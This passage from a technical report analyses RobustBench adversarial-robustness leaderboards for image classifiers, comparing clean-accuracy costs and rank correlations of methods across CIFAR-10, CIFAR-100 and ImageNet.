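| 4 | Redesigned WRN-70-16, 71.07% | WRN-28-10, 39.18% | MixedNUTS, 58.50% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16, 70.69% | WRN-28-10, 38.77% | ARES ConvNeXt-L, 58.48% |

MIMIR uses masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. It leads on ImageNet by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test images, and its smaller Swin-B scores 0.26 points below the ARES Swin-B. First place is therefore weak evidence that MIMIR is the better method. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one to recover some clean accuracy.

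According to the notes on RobustBench, the ten best CIFAR-10 entries and the six best CIFAR-100 entries all use generated images or build on a network that used them. The "extra data" column doesn't show this because it counts only photographs from outside the dataset.

### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares every listed network with ordinarily trained ones. The table shows the mean losses of clean accuracy in percentage points.

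| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 66.61% | 73.12% |
| Mean robust accuracy | 53.44% | 32.12% | 46.69% |
| Cost against the same or a similar architecture | 7.59 | 17.47 | 8.52 |
| Cost against exactly the same architecture | 7.92 | 13.96 | 8.52 |
| Cost against the best ordinary network | 12.01 | 29.47 | 17.88 |

The fifth row gives the fairest comparison, but on CIFAR-100 it covers only ten networks. For most of the others, Bunzel had to use a related architecture, such as WRN-40-8 in place of WRN-70-16. By either measure, robust networks lose about as much clean accuracy on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and much more on CIFAR-100.

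The ImageNet figures seem to include a network that isn't robust. Croce and colleagues list 29 robust networks and an undefended ResNet-50, and Bunzel's mean clean accuracy of 73.12% matches their scores only if the ResNet-50 is included. Without it, the mean accuracy loss rises from 8.5 to 8.8 points and mean robust accuracy rises from 46.7% to about 48.3%.

Bunzel also ranks the networks by AutoAttack score, even where an adaptive attack has produced a lower one. This puts MeanSparse first on all three lists instead of second or third. Its ImageNet score, 62.12%, is well above the 59.64% first reported for this network.

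### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

All 22 works on the CIFAR-100 list are also on the CIFAR-10 list. The next table compares nine entries that use the same method and network on both lists. Two of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. Cui and colleagues modified the divergence term in TRADES, and Pang and colleagues changed the definition of robust error that training minimizes.

| Method and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ranks |
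|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 42.66% | 1, 1 |
| Cui and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 67.73% | 39.18% | 2, 2 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 38.77% | 3, 3 |
| Gowal and colleagues, outside photographs, WRN-70-16 | 65.87% | 36.88% | 4, 4 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 34.64% | 5, 6 |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 63.35% | 33.05% | 6, 7 |
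| Pang and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 61.04% | 31.08% | 7, 9 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 32.06% | 8, 8 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, XCiT-L12 | 57.58% | 35.08% | 9, 5 |

The squared rank differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 22, so Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 22}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.82.$$

Most of the disagreement comes from XCiT-L12, which was adversarially trained on ImageNet before being fine-tuned on CIFAR. Without it, the rankings of the remaining eight entries differ only by a swap of two neighbours, and $\rho$ rises to 0.98. ImageNet pre-training apparently helps more on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class.

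With only nine entries, a different selection could give another result. A wider set of 28 pairs with the same method and network gives $\rho$ = 0.86, or 0.94 without the three XCiT networks. Some of these pairs still differ in their training data. According to RobustBench, the WRN-28-10s by Wang, Pang and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues used 50 million generated images for CIFAR-100 but 20 million for CIFAR-10.

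These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 and 0.50 for the eight training methods in the *Generalist++* experiments, probably because the leaderboard entries also differ in network size and training data. On both datasets, a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images will beat a small network trained without them, whichever loss each uses.

Nine of the 28 pairs use a WRN-34-10 without generated images or outside photographs. For these, $\rho$ falls to 0.68, and most of the remaining correlation comes from three methods that do poorly on both datasets. Among the other six, $\rho$ is −0.09, so the order on CIFAR-10 doesn't predict the order on CIFAR-100. The best of the six on CIFAR-10, with 58.04%, is the worst on CIFAR-100, with 30.35%. The six scores are within two points of each other on each dataset, so chance explains some of the change in order, but papers on new losses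 usually report differences of this size.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Seven works appear on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards. The table shows the best score for each. "Data filtering" is a 2024 method that trains on a selected part of the data, and the Robustness library is a 2019 software package that came with adversarially trained networks.

| Work | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet network | ImageNet |
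|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | WRN-94-16 | 73.10% | Swin-L | 58.92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Redesigned WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | Redesigned WRN-101-2 | 48.94% |
| MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 | 69.71% | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 58.50% |
| Data filtering | WRN-34-20 | 58.09% | WRN-50-2 | 40.60% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-L12 | 57.58% | XCiT-L12 | 47.60% |
| Robustness library | ResNet-50 | 49.25% | ResNet-50 | 29.22% |
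| Fast training | PreActResNet-18 | 43.21% | ResNet-50 | 26.24% |

Two pairs of neighbours swap places, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.93.$$

Only about one random order in 300 would agree this well or better, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the correlation reflects more than the methods themselves. MeanSparse and MixedNUTS both modify networks that other teams had already trained, and they rank near the top of each list because they started from some of the strongest networks available. The last two entries are also the oldest. Without these four works, only three remain, and two of them swap places between the datasets.

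The Robustness library leads Fast training by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 3.0 on ImageNet. Both used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the Fast training entry on CIFAR-10 used a smaller network, which may explain part of the larger gap there.

XCiT is the only family with the same networks on all three lists. The small, medium and large versions rank in the same order on each, but the gap between small and large is 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CIFAR-100 and 5.8 on ImageNet. This fits the earlier evidence that larger networks help more on ImageNet, although the CIFAR versions aren't independent of the ImageNet ones because they started from robust ImageNet weights.

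The choice of test images has little effect on rankings like these. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 of the listed ImageNet networks on their sample of 1,000 images. Every network scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher there than on RobustBench's 5,000 images, but the two rankings were almost identical ($\rho$ = 0.99).

### The 13.5-point lead that disappears

The network by Peng and colleagues leads XCiT-L12 by 13.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the two teams' networks tie on Reznik and colleagues' ImageNet sample.

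| | Peng and colleagues | XCiT-L12 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network size | about 267 million parameters | about 104 million |
| Generated images for CIFAR-10 | 50 million | none |
| Robust pre-training on ImageNet | no | yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 71.07% | 57.58% |
| ImageNet network size | 104.1 million parameters | 103.8 million |
| ImageNet robust accuracy, 1,000 images | 49.6% | 49.6% |
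| ImageNet robust accuracy, 5,000 images | 48.94% | 47.60% |

The design rules of Peng and colleagues also work on ImageNet. In their controlled comparison with a standard ResNet-50, the rules helped far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

The generated images account for the lead on CIFAR-10. When Peng and colleagues trained the same redesigned WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10's own images alone, it reached 52.13%, 5.5 points below XCiT-L12. Adding 50 million generated images raised its score by 18.9 points, putting it 13.5 points above XCiT-L12.

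Without generated images, however, the comparison favors XCiT-L12 because of its ImageNet pre-training. Debenedetti and colleagues' small XCiT did far worse on CIFAR-10 when it started from random weights, even with generated images. The list has no XCiT with both ImageNet pre-training and 50 million generated images, so we don't know how much of the 13.5-point lead would remain if both networks had the same data.

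On ImageNet, the two networks are the same size and neither uses these extra sources of images. The tie at 49.6% is partly luck, since the sample has only 1,000 images. On the larger sample, Peng and colleagues' network leads by 1.3 points, so it is probably slightly more robust. The radius also differs between the datasets, but this is unlikely to matter as much as the generated images, which added 18.9 points.

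### Entries that share a network

Leaderboards are more informative when two entries use the same network. MixedNUTS is a good example because it leaves the robust network's weights unchanged and mixes its output with that of an ordinary network. The lists don't name the robust networks it started from, but their architectures and the notes on training data point to the WRN-70-16s by Wang, Pang and colleagues on CIFAR and the ARES Swin-L on ImageNet. If that is right, the effects are as follows:

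| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% → 95.19% | 70.69% → 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 83.08% | 42.66% → 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% → 81.48% | 59.56% → 58.50% |

MixedNUTS loses about one point of robust accuracy on each dataset and gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 7.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet. The gain is largest on CIFAR-100, where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy the most and an ordinary network can therefore add the most. Here the CIFAR-10 result predicted the ImageNet result well, in both sign and size. But MixedNUTS is designed to recover clean accuracy, so this isn't a robustness gain that carried over.

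Data filtering can also be roughly compared across the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-34-20 trained with data filtering scores 58.09%, compared with 53.42% for the same architecture trained by Rice and colleagues with PGD and early stopping. On ImageNet, a WRN-50-2 trained with data filtering scores 40.60%, compared with 38.14% for another team's PGD-trained WRN-50-2. The gain is 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on ImageNet, or 10% and 4% of the baseline's robust error. It appears to carry over at about half the size in points. But each baseline comes from a different team with its own training recipe, which could account for several points.

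### Methods missing from the lists

The 98 CIFAR-10 entries come from 68 works, and 61 of these have no entry on the ImageNet list. Those 61 include TRADES, MART, adversarial weight perturbation and all the main works on generated images. The leaderboards therefore provide no evidence about how the most common CIFAR methods rank on ImageNet.

The imbalance is shrinking, because the ImageNet list has grown about fivefold since 2021 and the CIFAR-10 list by only about half, but it still affects studies that draw on the collection. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) gathered 71 robust CIFAR-10 networks but only 21 ImageNet networks for their tests of transferred attacks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*.

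Teams run the benchmark on their own networks and choose whether to submit the results, so the methods on both leaderboards are a biased sample. Suppose ten methods improve robustness on CIFAR-10 and six of them also improve it on ImageNet. If teams submit only CIFAR-10 results for the other four, every method on both leaderboards will have worked on both datasets. Gains would then appear to carry over every time, although the true rate in this example is 60%.

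For all three datasets, the leaderboards also omit published AutoAttack scores that are higher than the listed leader's. AdvXL, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, beats the leader by 11 points on ImageNet, and the ViT-L/2 networks by Wu, Song and colleagues beat the leaders by more than a point on both CIFAR datasets. According to Bunzel, the newest listed network dates from 2024, so newer methods such as *Generalist++* are missing too.

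### Published correlations

Training every candidate on every dataset avoids the selection problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs, in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*. Their networks repeat a small block with six connections, and each connection is one of five operations, such as a 3×3 convolution or a direct copy of the input. This gives 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. They trained every distinct design three times on each of three datasets with seven-step PGD, which took about 107,000 GPU hours.

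Wu and colleagues ranked the designs by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, and describe the correlation across datasets as high. They suggest searching on a small dataset to find robust designs for larger ones. But ImageNet-16-120 contains images from only 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16×16 pixels, which is smaller than CIFAR's images. The radius was 8/255 on all three datasets. The experiment tests whether the rankings hold when the subject matter and number of classes change, but not whether they hold with the larger images and smaller radius of full ImageNet.

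The correlation also covers many poor designs. On CIFAR-10, the designs rank in almost the same order by clean accuracy as by accuracy under PGD ($\rho$ = 0.985), probably because some are too weak to do either task well. Wu and colleagues note that the two rankings agree less among the best designs. There is also little to gain near the top, since the best design reached 48.2% under PGD on CIFAR-10 and a random search of 150 designs found one with about 47% on average.

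Another published correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR concerns clean accuracy. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) took six architectures adversarially trained on ImageNet at the same radius and fine-tuned them on other datasets. Clean accuracy on ImageNet explained 97% of the variation in clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the six networks ranked in the same order on all three datasets. With ordinary training, it explained 79% and 82%. The result is useful for choosing a network to fine-tune, but it doesn't show whether networks also rank in the same order by robust accuracy.

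Measuring the rank correlation of robust accuracy between CIFAR and full-size ImageNet would take far less compute than the architecture search. A two-step ResNet-50 run takes an estimated 570 GPU hours, so training ten methods once each on ImageNet would take about 5,700. That is roughly a twentieth of what Wu and colleagues used, although the estimate assumes faster GPUs than theirs.
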